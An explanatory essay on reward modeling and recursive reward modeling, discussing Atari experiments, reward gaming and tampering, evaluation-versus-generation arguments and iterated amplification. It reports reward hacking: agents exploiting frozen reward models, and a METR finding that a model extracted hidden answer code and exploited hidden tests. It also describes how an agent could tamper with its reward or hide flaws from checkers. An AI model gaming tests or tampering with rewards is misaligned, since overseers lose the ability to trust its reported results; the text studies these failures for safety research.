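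In other games, the reward model struggled to learn how much better one clip was than another, because a person comparing two clips gives the same answer whether they are worth 11 and 10 points or 100 and 10. This was part of the problem in Seaquest, where a submarine has to collect divers and bring them to the surface. The agents never learned to surface and kept shooting enemies instead. They scored about 500, compared with 12,400 for a similar agent trained on the true score.

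Human feedback was clearly worse than synthetic feedback in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. In Breakout and Pong, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they penalised deaths, which the game doesn't, and the agent became passive. Annotators got between 5% and 10% of comparisons wrong, which hardly mattered in most games but did a lot of damage in Montezuma's Revenge.

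Annotators sometimes preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. They meant this as encouragement, but it trapped the agent in unproductive, repetitive behaviour. The contractors had followed instructions to judge only the outcome they could see, so carelessness probably wasn't the cause. It is hard for people to predict how an agent will respond to a hint.

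### The frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues also took the reward model from a successful run, stopped updating it with human feedback, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. Although the new agent had a finished reward model from the start, it did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward models were updated during training, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the predicted reward rose sharply during training while the game score collapsed.

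The new agent had found behaviour that the reward model overvalued. The researchers attribute this partly to timing. The learned reward generally matched the true one over long stretches of play but was less accurate from moment to moment, and in some games an agent could exploit rewards that came at slightly the wrong time. Human error was probably not the cause, because the frozen models had presumably learned from a program that made no mistakes. The team picked the best of several runs, and only one run per game used human feedback.

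Christiano and colleagues had seen something similar in 2017 when they collected all the feedback at the start of training. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

Training the reward model alongside the agent largely prevented this. When an agent starts exploiting a loophole, the behaviour appears in the clips, the annotator marks it down, and the reward model changes. Game scores still sometimes fell while predicted reward rose, especially when the feedback contained errors, but the falls were temporary. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models and conclude that continuing feedback is effective at preventing it in Atari games.

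That conclusion seems right for Atari, where a bad result usually shows in the score. But it depends on the annotator recognising the exploit in a 1.7-second clip. Someone who couldn't tell a good business plan from one that only looks good would keep approving the wrong one, however often they were asked. Recursive reward modeling is meant for such cases.

### Getting enough feedback, in the right places

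Leike and colleagues support their hope of solving every specification problem by arguing that this is possible in principle. If there are any histories of actions and observations in which an agent behaves as the user wants, one can define a reward function that gives reward only while the agent's history is one of them. An agent that maximises this reward perfectly will behave as the user wants.

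Leike and colleagues recognise that the argument only shows that a suitable reward function exists. A network still has to be able to represent that function and learn it from a realistic amount of feedback. They assume that machine learning can capture a user's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They then describe five obstacles and suggest exploring ten approaches that might help.

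The *amount of feedback* is an obstacle because tasks outside games are more complicated and people's time is limited. In practice, a reward model has to generalise from a few thousand answers, whereas with unlimited feedback it could memorise the right reward for every situation. One suggestion is to use *existing data*. Leike and colleagues estimate that all the full-length films in the Internet Movie Database come to about 500,000 hours, and that people could annotate them for about \$50 million. Another is *hierarchical feedback*. For example, the user of a novel-writing agent could judge spelling and tone passage by passage, and the plot over the whole book. Users could also give feedback in *natural language*, which conveys more information than a choice between clips.

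*Uncertainty estimates* might save feedback too, by limiting requests to cases where the reward model was unsure. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked people about the clips on which the models disagreed most, but in some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random. Ibarz and colleagues found no improvement over random choice and dropped the idea.

The obstacle of *feedback distribution* is that a reward model is reliable only in situations like those it trained on, but the agent keeps reaching new ones. More feedback doesn't help much if it comes from the wrong situations. The model needs to be accurate even about situations the agent has never been in, or the agent will have no reason to seek out the good ones and avoid the bad ones. *Online feedback*, which people keep giving during training, helps because the clips they judge show the agent's current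 behavior. Good uncertainty estimates from the reward model could also be used to identify unfamiliar cases for a person to judge, although Leike and colleagues say that deep learning could not yet provide good enough estimates.

It might also help to choose a network with a better *inductive bias*, meaning its built-in tendency to generalise in a particular way. Typical networks in 2018 extended their predictions in straight lines beyond the training data, so the predicted reward could grow without limit as inputs became more extreme. An agent that maximises reward would have an incentive to find such inputs.

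### Reward gaming and reward tampering

Leike and colleagues divide *reward hacking* into two kinds. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in what the reward function rewards, as the boat did in the lagoon and the new agents did with the frozen reward models. In reward tampering, the agent interferes with the process that computes the reward. It might alter the user's feedback, the observations the reward model receives, the code, or the memory location that stores the reward.

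Existing examples of tampering were rather contrived. A bug in Super Mario World lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, so in theory an agent could write itself a higher score. The bucket in the tomato-watering gridworld also looks like tampering under this definition, because it changes what the agent observes and not the tomatoes. DeepMind had listed it under reward gaming a year earlier, however.

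Gaming and tampering need different remedies. A better reward model can in principle fix gaming, and developers could improve the model through online feedback or *adversarial training*. In adversarial training, they would train other agents to search for weaknesses in the reward model, have a person review what those agents find, and add the person's answers to the training data. This may require more feedback than is practical to collect. An accurate reward model does not protect against tampering, because the agent bypasses or changes the model. Developers would have to secure the software, the hardware and the feedback.

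*Model-based reinforcement learning* might remove the incentive to tamper. A model-based agent learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to plan. Suppose it considers changing its reward function so that it gets a high reward for doing nothing. If it evaluates the resulting future with its current reward function, doing nothing is worth very little, so it has no reason to make the change.

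Leike and colleagues thought that reward gaming might be the most serious weakness of their method, and did not know whether better reward models would be enough to stop it in practice. The question was still open in 2026. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated in the same setup. The tests were designed to estimate a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In one task GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it submitted intermediate work containing exploits that revealed the hidden tests.

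The result depends on how METR counts the attempts in which the model cheated. METR normally counts them as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these figures robust. The tests were run after training, so they don't show how the model learned to cheat, and METR thinks the wording of the instructions may also affect how often it cheats. Even so, a developer who rewarded a model for passing such tests without noticing the cheating would have the same problem Ibarz and colleagues had with the frozen reward model, where the measured score rose for the wrong reason.

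In guidelines from September 2026, OpenAI recommended not rewarding such hacks in training and adjusting the automatic graders to penalise them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This only works for hacks that the graders or reviewers can identify. METR is somewhat reassured because GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly obvious. It would worry more if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid getting caught.

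### Outcomes that the agent has to avoid entirely

In a simulator, a mistake at worst means restarting the program. A real assistant might send a disastrous email, and a cooking robot might use a poisonous ingredient. Leike and colleagues call these *unacceptable outcomes*. The agent has to learn to avoid them without ever causing them, which is difficult because ordinary feedback concerns things that have already happened.

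One remedy is *off-policy feedback*, which covers situations the agent has not been in. The user could describe likely pitfalls in advance or judge imaginary scenarios. A model-based agent could then recognise a bad outcome while planning and avoid it. Leike and colleagues also suggest learning *side-constraints*, which block certain actions. A penalty is weaker because a large enough later reward can outweigh it. An agent that loses 100 points for sending a harmful email will still send it if it expects to gain 150 as a result. To use side-constraints, though, the user has to know which actions might lead to disaster, and may need help from other agents to identify them.

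Reddy and colleagues, in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), tested the idea of asking people about imaginary behaviour. Their method, ReQueST, has a program compose sequences of behaviour that no agent has carried out, and the reward model learns from people's feedback on them. An agent then plans its actions using the learned reward. The program looks for four kinds of sequence:

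- ones about which the reward model is most uncertain
- ones with the highest predicted reward, to expose reward hacking
- ones with the lowest predicted reward, to learn about unsafe situations without entering them
- ones unlike anything in the data so far

ReQueST searches for the highest predicted reward as a direct response to the problem with the frozen reward model. Ibarz and colleagues discovered what their reward models overvalued only after an agent had learned to exploit those errors, while ReQueST looks for them beforehand. In the ReQueST experiments, agents ended up performing at least twice as well as agents trained with methods adapted from earlier work, and the reward models still worked when the agents began from different starting situations.

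This is good evidence that off-policy feedback can work where a program can simulate the environment convincingly. Leike and colleagues had warned that imaginary videos of unfamiliar situations might leave out important details or make no sense to people. That problem is likely to be worst for rare disasters, because there is little data showing what they look like.

### The reward-result gap

An agent can also behave badly when its reward model is right. Leike and colleagues define the *reward-result gap* as the difference between the reward model and the reward function that the agent seems to be maximising, judging by its behaviour. The definition assumes perfect inverse reinforcement learning, which is the process of working out a reward function from behaviour. Nobody can do this perfectly, so the gap is hard to measure. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and a reward of zero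 for everything fits any behaviour.

An agent may fail to do what its reward model rewards, and many of the causes are ordinary training problems. Rewards may be too rare for the agent to learn from, the agent may explore too little, or badly chosen settings may stall training. The agent can also face changed conditions or an attacker. Leike and colleagues suggest adversarial training, uncertainty estimates and better inductive biases. They add that the reward model might have to do more than describe what the user wants, for example by steering the agent away from places where it tends to go wrong.

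None of these training problems describes the shield-gathering agent very well, and critics of the proposal later concentrated on such cases of inner misalignment.

Ibarz and colleagues consider four possible explanations for a low score in their Atari experiments: the reward model may not fit the feedback, the agent may not maximise the learned reward, the annotators may have made mistakes, or they may have wanted something different from what the game rewards. Synthetic feedback rules out the last two. The team could estimate how much each one mattered by comparing results with and without synthetic feedback, and by deliberately adding errors to the synthetic answers. Outside games, there is no true score to make that comparison possible.

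### Reasons to trust an agent

Even if training has gone well, the user needs some way of knowing that. Leike and colleagues discuss five sources of evidence.

Design choices can make a system easier to check. If the reward model is separate from the policy, the user can examine what the agent is trying to achieve without understanding how it does so. Designers can also split the policy in two. One part writes a plan that people can read, such as a recipe or a research proposal, and the other carries it out once the user has approved it.

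*Testing* can apply to both the policy and the reward model. Developers can hold out some of the user's feedback and check whether the reward model predicts it, run the agent in environments such as the gridworlds, or have an attacker try to make it misbehave. The Atari results show that a reward model can match the user's judgment of everything earlier agents did and still be wrong about what the next agent will do. Hero was among the games where the learned reward closely matched the true score over 1,000 steps, but it was also one of the three where a new agent exploited the frozen reward model.

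*Interpretability* might let people see what an agent pays attention to when it decides, or translate some of a network's internal activity into words. Leike and colleagues thought recent progress gave reason for optimism, though most networks were still black boxes.

*Formal verification* would prove that a policy or a reward function has certain properties, such as leaving the off-switch alone. By 2018 researchers had verified networks with over a million parameters. But someone first has to state the property precisely. Leike and colleagues suggest learning that statement from people as well. The proof would then be only as reliable as the learned statement. If developers also train the network to be easy to verify, it may learn to exploit mistakes in the statement, just as the new Atari agents exploited the frozen reward models.

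With *theoretical guarantees*, researchers would know in advance how much data a learning algorithm needs, or how often it will be wrong. Leike and colleagues described "a dire lack" of such guarantees for deep neural networks.

They hoped that this kind of evidence could eventually go into *safety certificates*, which would convince a third party that a system is safe. A certificate might be a score on a secret test that an outside organisation holds, or a proof that a computer can check. Developers could use certificates to show that they comply with regulations and to reduce the pressure to compete by cutting corners.

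OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposed similar evidence for training runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a defensible, structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular setting. OpenAI wants documentation approaching that standard before a developer continues any major reinforcement learning run, though it calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Its guidelines cover only this training, not a model's later deployment, as The Indian Express reported. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

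### Where the agenda falls in the taxonomy

The November paper cites the three-part taxonomy but doesn't use it to classify the obstacles it describes. Most of them involve specification, as expected of a proposal to solve specification problems. Learning the specification also creates a new robustness problem, because the reward model is a network that can fail in unfamiliar conditions and lead even an agent that works perfectly to pursue the wrong goal.

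The five routes to trust belong mostly to assurance, but only if the term includes checks made before a system runs, whereas Ortega and Maini had running systems in mind. Interpretability helps with monitoring, and approving plans gives the user some control. Nothing else among the five would let an operator intervene, so even a certified agent would still need an off-switch.

| Obstacle or route to trust | Category | Reason |
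|---|---|---|
| Amount of feedback | Specification | With too little feedback, the reward model doesn't capture what the user wants |
| Feedback distribution | Specification and robustness | The reward model fails in new situations and gives the agent the wrong goal |
| Reward gaming | Specification | The reward model rewards behaviour that the user doesn't want |
| Reward tampering | Specification and robustness | The agent has an incentive to interfere, and the reward process has to withstand it |
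| Unacceptable outcomes | Mostly robustness | The agent has to explore safely and cope with disturbances |
| Reward-result gap | Mostly robustness | The reward may be right, but the agent's behaviour doesn't match it |
| Design choices | Specification and assurance | A separate reward model is easier to check, and the user can reject a plan |
| Testing | Assurance, broadly understood | Tests can reveal failures before the agent goes into use |
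| Interpretability | Assurance | People can monitor how the system reaches its decisions |
| Formal verification | Assurance, broadly understood | A proof can show that the system stays within stated limits |
| Theoretical guarantees | Assurance, broadly understood | They limit in advance how wrong a learning algorithm can be |

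## The recursive step: using trained agents to help judge the next agent

Reward modeling needs a user who can tell good behaviour from bad. The Atari annotators could usually do this after watching a clip for a few seconds, but Leike and colleagues list tasks where a person can look at the result and still not know whether it is good. Machine code is too technical for most people, and a folded protein or a company's computer network is too complicated. The effects of introducing a new gene into an ecosystem may not appear for years. For such tasks, Leike and colleagues want the user to get help from agents the user has already trained on easier tasks.

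### The two assumptions

The proposal rests on two assumptions:

- Machine learning can learn the user's intentions "to a sufficiently high accuracy".
- For many tasks that people want solved, "evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior".

Leike and colleagues support the assumption about intentions by pointing out that most people learn what others want. Intentions are fuzzy, but networks learn other fuzzy distinctions, such as the visual difference between cats and dogs, from enough labelled pictures. Some intentions may be impossible to define precisely, so a system might have to learn them. Leike and colleagues consider adversarial inputs and distributional shift relevant to the assumption but compatible with it.

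The comparison with cats and dogs makes reward modeling look a little easier than it is. An agent in training searches for behaviour that its reward model overrates, whereas people using a cat classifier don't normally train a second network to find pictures it gets wrong. The accuracy a reward model needs therefore depends on how hard the agent searches.

The assumption that evaluating a task is easier than doing it could mean that evaluation takes less labour or fewer insights. "Easier" could also mean something closer to computer scientists' formal measures of difficulty. If the assumption is true, recursion becomes possible because helping to evaluate a task is a smaller job than doing it.

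Leike and colleagues make an exception for tasks with very few possible outcomes, such as yes-or-no questions. Suppose a user shows an agent a road map and asks whether any round trip visits every town exactly once. If the agent only answers "yes", the user would have to solve the puzzle to check the answer. Leike and colleagues suggest also asking for an explanation, because explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce. Here the agent could give the route, and the user could check it by tracing it on the map.

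The repair works less well when the answer is "no", because no known kind of short explanation works for every map that lacks such a route.

### The procedure

The procedure starts with ordinary reward modeling and builds on it.

1. The user trains an agent, $A_1$, on a task whose results they can judge alone.
2. The user trains another agent, $A_2$, on a harder task. $A_1$ helps the user evaluate what $A_2$ does, and the user's feedback trains the reward model that $A_2$ learns from.
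3. The user continues in the same way. At step $k$, agent $A_{k-1}$ helps the user evaluate $A_k$.

The user still gives the feedback, but a helper might look up background information, summarise a large amount of data, interpret what is happening inside the new agent, or solve a smaller problem the user hands over.

$A_1$ and $A_2$ have different tasks. If $A_2$ writes software, $A_1$ might learn to find bugs in it. Leike and colleagues say that the procedure can scale only if the helper's task is simpler than the next agent's and in a narrower domain. The user relies on $A_2$ to judge $A_3$, and relied on $A_1$ to judge whether $A_2$ was helping well. Unless the tasks get simpler and narrower at each step down the chain, it never reaches one that a person can judge alone.

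Leike and colleagues think it may work better to train the agents all together than one after another, though sequential training is easier to explain. A bug finder that has practised only on a beginner's code may miss the mistakes of a much better programmer. If it trains alongside the programming agent, it keeps practising on the kind of code it will have to check. The agents could also share network parameters, or be copies of one agent in different roles.

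As $k$ grows, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation, judging in broader terms and leaving more of the details to the helpers. Leike and colleagues expect users to delegate this way only once they trust the helpers. Delegating makes limited human feedback go further, but the user sees less of what they are approving.

### Evaluating a fantasy novel

One of Leike and colleagues' examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. With ordinary reward modeling, the user would have to read an entire novel for each piece of feedback. A helper could read it for them and report on it. Leike and colleagues suggest four jobs for the helper, shown here with invented reports and checks:

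| Helper's job | What it might report | How the user could check the report |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the plot | The heir loses her crown in chapter 3 and wins it back in chapter 40 | Have the helper summarise a short story that the user has read |
| Check spelling and grammar | There are 40 mistakes, with page numbers | Look up a few of them |
| Summarise how the characters develop | The villain changes sides for no apparent reason | Read the scenes before and after the change |
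| Assess the flow of the prose | Part two is repetitive | Read some pages of part two |

Each job is simpler than writing a novel, because it concerns one aspect of the book and produces much less text. Most educated people could do this work, so the user can train the helper with reward modeling. One agent could do all four jobs, or each job could have its own agent.

The user then has to combine the reports into one judgment. Leike and colleagues don't give a formula for this, but the user could compare drafts the way the Atari annotators compared clips. Suppose the first draft has perfect spelling, but its villain dies in chapter 12 and reappears in chapter 30 without explanation. The second draft has 40 spelling mistakes and a plot that makes sense. A user who cares more about the plot picks the second draft. The reward model learns from many such choices how much plot matters to this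 user compared with spelling, and the novelist agent learns to write accordingly.

The helpers' jobs have to cover everything the user cares about. If the helpers don't assess some aspect, Leike and colleagues warn, the new agent might take that aspect in an arbitrary and undesirable direction. None of the four jobs above includes checking whether the book is original. Well-known fantasy novels have good plots, characters and prose, so the agent could get excellent reports by retelling one of them with the names changed.

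Leike and colleagues hope that recursion can help here too. One agent could propose a list of aspects to evaluate, and another could suggest what the list leaves out. Feedback on the list could also come from real-world results, such as how readers respond to the finished book. But readers take months to respond, and sales figures would be another stand-in for quality that an agent could exploit.

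Even a complete list might not be enough. A novel can have a sensible plot, believable characters and clean prose and still be dull, and a user who reads only the reports may never notice. They could read a few chapters to check, but sampling is less useful for a task like writing machine code, where the user could not judge the sample either.

### The company analogy and the inductive argument

Leike and colleagues compare the scheme to a company in which managers evaluate their employees, with help from other teams, and raise or lower salaries accordingly. Each manager is evaluated on how well their team does, and this continues up to the chief executive, who instructs the managers. The user teaches employees their jobs, teaches managers how to evaluate, and instructs the chief executive. If every employee is very competent, the company can solve problems that no single person could solve,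 or even evaluate quickly.

The analogy makes it plausible that an organisation can do work that none of its members fully understands. This goes wrong in real companies when employees learn to satisfy their evaluation instead of doing what it was meant to encourage, as they often do. Rudner and Toner's office workers, who sat through the yearly training session and ignored it, would have passed any attendance check. Real companies can rely on common sense their employees already have, while the user of recursive reward modeling has to train every agent in the hierarchy.

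Leike and colleagues also give a more formal reason for hope, an analogy with mathematical induction. To prove a statement about all the natural numbers by induction, a mathematician shows that it holds for 1, and that whenever it holds for one number, it holds for the next. Here the statement would be that agent $A_k$ is aligned.

- *Starting case.* $A_1$ is aligned, because the user could judge its work alone and trained it by reward modeling.
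- *Inductive step.* If $A_{k-1}$ is aligned, the user can rely on its help to give good feedback on $A_k$, and reward modeling then makes $A_k$ aligned as well.

Leike and colleagues say the argument holds only if reward modeling produces aligned agents and there is a limit on how far errors accumulate. The first condition requires overcoming every obstacle that reward modeling faces without recursion, and it has to hold at every level. An agent like the shield-gatherer, which behaved well in training while pursuing the wrong goal, would fail this condition, but the user might not notice and go on to use it to judge the next agent.

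Even if $A_{k-1}$ is aligned, the inductive step needs it to be capable enough to see what is wrong with $A_k$'s work. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites one reason for concern, a 2025 finding by Engels and colleagues that several forms of nested oversight succeed less often as the overseen system gets stronger.

### How errors could accumulate

In mathematical induction, if a statement is true for one number, it is exactly true for the next, but an agent can be slightly misaligned. Leike and colleagues call it an important open question whether mistakes by $A_{k-1}$ lead to larger mistakes in the training of $A_k$.

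Some invented numbers, which do not come from Leike and colleagues, show how much this could matter. Suppose each level evaluates correctly 95% of the time, and a mistake at any level spoils the final result. The chance that ten levels all get it right is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

Leike and colleagues hope that training can be made self-correcting, for example by using groups of agents or by training agents to look for mistakes. Suppose that each level has three checkers instead of one, each right 95% of the time, and that the user goes with the majority. The majority is right if all three checkers are right or if exactly two are:

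$$0.95^3 + 3 \times 0.95^2 \times 0.05 \approx 0.993$$

Ten levels of this kind would leave about a 93% chance of a correct result.

The improvement from 60% to 93% depends on the checkers making their mistakes independently, which is doubtful. The same user trains them all, probably on similar data, and if they share parameters or are copies of one agent, they will tend to make the same mistakes. A user who wrongly values hitting the ball over scoring points, as some Atari annotators did, would teach this to all three. If the checkers always made the same mistakes, a majority vote would not help, and the figure would fall back to 60%. If each checker made five mistakes in a hundred, and all three checkers shared three of those five, the figure after ten levels would be about 73%.

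The calculation also assumes that checkers make mistakes at random. In training, $A_k$ learns whatever earns approval, so it tends to find the cases where its checkers are wrong, as the Atari agents did with their frozen reward models. A checker that is right about 95% of ordinary behaviour may be right much less often about the behaviour $A_k$ learns.

In another respect, the calculation is too pessimistic, because a later level might correct an earlier mistake. Let $e_k$ be the error at level $k$. Suppose that a fixed multiple $c$ of the previous level's error carries over and that each level adds a new error $d$:

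$$e_k = c\,e_{k-1} + d$$

If $c$ is 0.5 and $d$ is 1%, the error starts at 1% and never goes above 2%, however many levels there are. If $c$ is 1.2, the error reaches about 26% after ten levels and keeps growing. In this model, the inductive argument holds only if $c$ stays below 1.

### A game of plans and weaknesses

Leike and colleagues use an analogy with logic to suggest how much recursion could add. In ordinary reward modeling, an agent proposes some behaviour $x$ and the user decides whether it is good enough. If $\varphi(x)$ means that the user accepts $x$, the agent has to solve

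$$\exists x\; \varphi(x)$$

which means "there is an $x$ that the user accepts". With one level of recursion, $A_2$ proposes $x$ and $A_1$ responds with some assistance $y$. The formula then becomes

$$\exists x\; \forall y\; \varphi(x, y)$$

which means "there is an $x$ that the user accepts whatever $y$ is". The symbols $\exists$ ("there is") and $\forall$ ("for all") are called quantifiers, and here they alternate.

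It isn't obvious why assistance should correspond to "for all". A reader asked about this in the comments on Vika's post, thinking that recursion meant splitting a task into parts. Leike replied that in recursive reward modeling only the evaluation gets split up, and he described a game. One agent proposes a plan, and the other points out the plan's largest weakness. The user decides whether this really is a weakness and how serious it is, and judges the plan on that basis. (Leike's comment swaps the labels of the agents. In the paper, the helper is $A_1$.)

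Suppose a user wants to move an office across town in one day, and only two things could go wrong:

| Plan proposed by $A_2$ | $A_1$ objects that a van could break down | $A_1$ objects that it could rain |
|---|---|---|
| One large van | Plan fails | Plan passes |
| Staff carry the boxes on foot | Plan passes | Plan fails |
| Two smaller vans | Plan passes | Plan passes |

$A_2$ wins if the plan passes, and $A_1$ wins if it fails. Against a good opponent, $A_2$ loses if it chooses the single large van, because $A_1$ will mention breakdowns, or the walk, because $A_1$ will mention rain. Only the two smaller vans pass whichever problem $A_1$ mentions. The formula is true because the table has a row in which every entry is a pass, and $A_2$ wins by finding that row.

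If $A_1$ has never learned that vans break down, the plan with a single large van also wins. The user isn't warned about breakdowns and may approve a bad plan.

Deeper recursion adds more quantifiers. With three agents, $A_3$ could propose a plan, $A_2$ could name a weakness, and $A_1$ could look for a reason the weakness doesn't matter. Leike added that, in practice, the user's judgments don't have to be pass or fail.

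Two terms from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, make the analogy more exact. *P* is the class of yes-or-no problems a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. *NP* is the class for which a computer can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer that quickly. The round-trip puzzle is in NP because checking a route is quick, but finding one can take exponential time with known methods. If the user can check $\varphi$ quickly and the proposals aren't too long, ordinary reward modeling corresponds to solving problems in NP. Most researchers believe that each extra alternation of quantifiers leads to a larger class.

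Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, showed that recursive reward modeling could in theory solve any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. He later extended this result in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020) to EXP, the problems that a computer can solve in exponential time.

In the forum discussion, however, Paul Christiano called the analogy loose, because agents don't really find the optimal answer at each step. This matters most for "for all" claims. If $A_1$ finds no weakness in a plan, we can conclude that the plan has none only if $A_1$ would have found any that existed, and a trained agent finds only the weaknesses it has learned to look for. Hubinger's results also assume optimal agents. Some problems in EXP provably take exponential time, so no fast agent could play perfectly on all of them.

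Leike and colleagues also note that basically every formal statement mathematicians care about uses a finite number of alternating quantifiers, which they take to suggest that recursive reward modeling could cover a very general range of tasks. But a statement can have this form without anyone being able to settle it. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It needs only one "for all" over a condition that a computer can check, yet mathematicians have failed to prove it in more than 250 years. The comparison with NP also depends on a limit to how long a proposal can be, while the numbers in Goldbach's conjecture have no upper limit.

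### Where checking is as hard as doing

Computer scientists widely believe that P and NP are different, which would mean that some solutions are quick to check but hard to find. Leike and colleagues say this supports their assumption that, for many relevant problems, evaluating outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior.

If P and NP differ, evaluation is easier than generation for some problems in NP, which contains only problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check. That wouldn't show how many of the tasks people care about are like them. A comment on the forum post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* argues that most real-world problems are outside NP. Someone shopping for a fridge, for instance, can't easily write down a precise test for which one will serve them best in the long run.

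Recursive reward modeling addresses the fridge problem by having the reward model learn the missing test from the user. For such tasks, though, the assumption that evaluation is easier depends on machine learning being able to learn what the user wants, and complexity theory provides no evidence that it can.

Everyday examples are better evidence, and they show that checking work can be easier than doing it, about as hard, or harder. The AI researcher Jason Wei gives several in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, and so does writing some data-processing programs. Checking every claim in an essay may take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people would take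 years.

Wei also points out that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes it trivial to mark a maths competition, and a good set of tests makes it quick to check code. A helper in recursive reward modeling would similarly make checking easier for the user, though it couldn't easily speed up a diet trial.

In a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike gave the example of a language model that writes a whole code base. People are bad at finding subtle bugs, but if another model points out a possible bug, they can much more easily judge whether it is real. He conceded that evaluating something is sometimes harder than producing it, since encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing one's name is easier than telling whether a scribble is one's signature. He thought the important question was whether such exceptions include the tasks people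 care about, and he claimed that evaluation is easier for academic research, including alignment research.

The bug example is convincing because confirming a bug is usually much easier than finding it. But the user also wants to know that the code has no serious bugs left, and no single bug report can establish that. This is the "for all" in the game of plans and weaknesses. To rule out serious bugs, a bug finder has to search the whole program, and an agent that gained from hiding a flaw would need only one good place to hide it. Recursive reward modeling can therefore be good at exposing flaws and still give the user little reason to believe that none remain.

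Research is a harder case than Leike's claim suggests. The 2018 paper describes an agent that runs experiments and writes up the results. Its helper reviews whether the experiments were done correctly and whether the write-up is accurate, clear, new and interesting. Leike and colleagues say that judging a research result is often much easier than producing one, and that peer reviewers do it routinely. But *LLM verification* (2025) lists the quality of an academic paper and the soundness of a human-written proof among the things that take a lot of effort to verify. A reviewer can often spot a weak paper in an afternoon, but may need to repeat the experiment to catch a subtle mistake or fraud. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike called it a very general principle that evaluation is easier than generation, which is harder to defend than the 2018 wording, "for many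 tasks".

The amount of work matters as well as its difficulty. The software researcher Martin Monperrus argues that human code review worked because authors and reviewers worked at similar speeds. AI systems now produce plausible code faster than people can read it, and he concludes that the only stable arrangement is for AI to both write and review the code. Recursive reward modeling also gives most of the reviewing to AI, but a person still teaches the reviewers and gives the final feedback.

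Mathematics offers an unusually good kind of check. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that informal expert review will not keep up as machine-made arguments become more superhuman, and recommends formal proofs, written in languages such as Lean, that a computer can check line by line. Someone still has to decide whether the statement proved is the one they wanted, which is closer to learning the user's intentions than to checking a solution.

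It also matters how much easier evaluation is than doing the task. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, alignment researcher John Wentworth guesses that he and Christiano disagree because Christiano believes checking is generally easy in some sense. This is a stronger claim than saying that checking is easier than doing.

Leike and colleagues assume only that evaluating work is easier than doing it, and use recursion to reduce the evaluation to something a person can manage. As an invented example, suppose a task takes 10,000 hours, and evaluating any piece of work takes a tenth as long as doing it. Judging the task then takes 1,000 hours, judging that evaluation takes 100, and after four steps the user's part takes one hour. If evaluation takes nine-tenths as long, getting down to an hour takes 88 steps. If each step is 95% reliable, the chance of making no mistakes is about 81%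 over four steps and about 1% over 88.

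## Recursive reward modeling and iterated amplification on the same task

Recursive reward modeling divides up the job of judging a piece of work. Iterated amplification, Paul Christiano's more general framework, can also divide up the work itself. In their 2018 paper, Christiano and colleagues tested a version that does this.

### Amplification and distillation

Iterated amplification alternates two procedures, as Christiano explained in the comments on Vika's post. *Amplification* makes an agent more capable, usually by splitting a task into pieces and running the agent on each piece. The amplified system gives better answers than the agent alone but is slow, because every answer takes many calls to the agent. *Distillation* uses the amplified system to train a new, fast agent, which is then amplified in the next round.

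Suppose an assistant can answer simple questions in a second. A person with a harder question might spend ten minutes asking the assistant ten simple ones and thinking about the replies, and reach a better answer than the assistant would. A new assistant trains on many of these better answers until it can give similar ones in a second. The person can then ask the new assistant ten questions that the old one could not have handled.

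Christiano hoped that the final agent would be aligned if the process started from something aligned and three conditions held:

- Amplification preserves alignment.
- Distillation preserves alignment, as long as the teacher is "smart enough" relative to the agent it trains.
- Amplification produces teachers that are smart enough.

This is the same kind of inductive argument that Leike and colleagues make for recursive reward modeling, but with each round divided into two steps. The division appealed to Christiano mainly because each step looks easier than the whole problem, though he expected at least one of them to contain almost all the difficulty.

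Either step could fail. In amplification, several assistants might each answer a harmless chemistry question and together help someone make a poison, although any one of them would have refused if it had seen the whole request. In distillation, a teacher who can't tell a good answer from a subtly bad one will pass on the bad one. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI was among those who doubted that the process would preserve alignment.

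Game-playing programs already learned in a similar way. DeepMind's AlphaZero chooses a move by searching ahead, guided by a neural network, and the network then trains to predict what the search will find. The search plays better than the network alone, so the network can keep learning from it. But the rules of Go determine who has won, and Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks without such an external objective. In their method, what counts as a good answer is implicit in how the person chooses subquestions and combines the replies, so the agent has to learn the goal while it is becoming competent.

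### Five puzzles and a program in place of the expert

Christiano and colleagues call the human expert $H$ and the agent $X$, and write $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$ for the expert working with copies of the agent. They limited their experiments to answering questions. The expert puts a fixed number of subquestions to $X$, one after another, and then answers the original question. Training consists of four processes that run in parallel:

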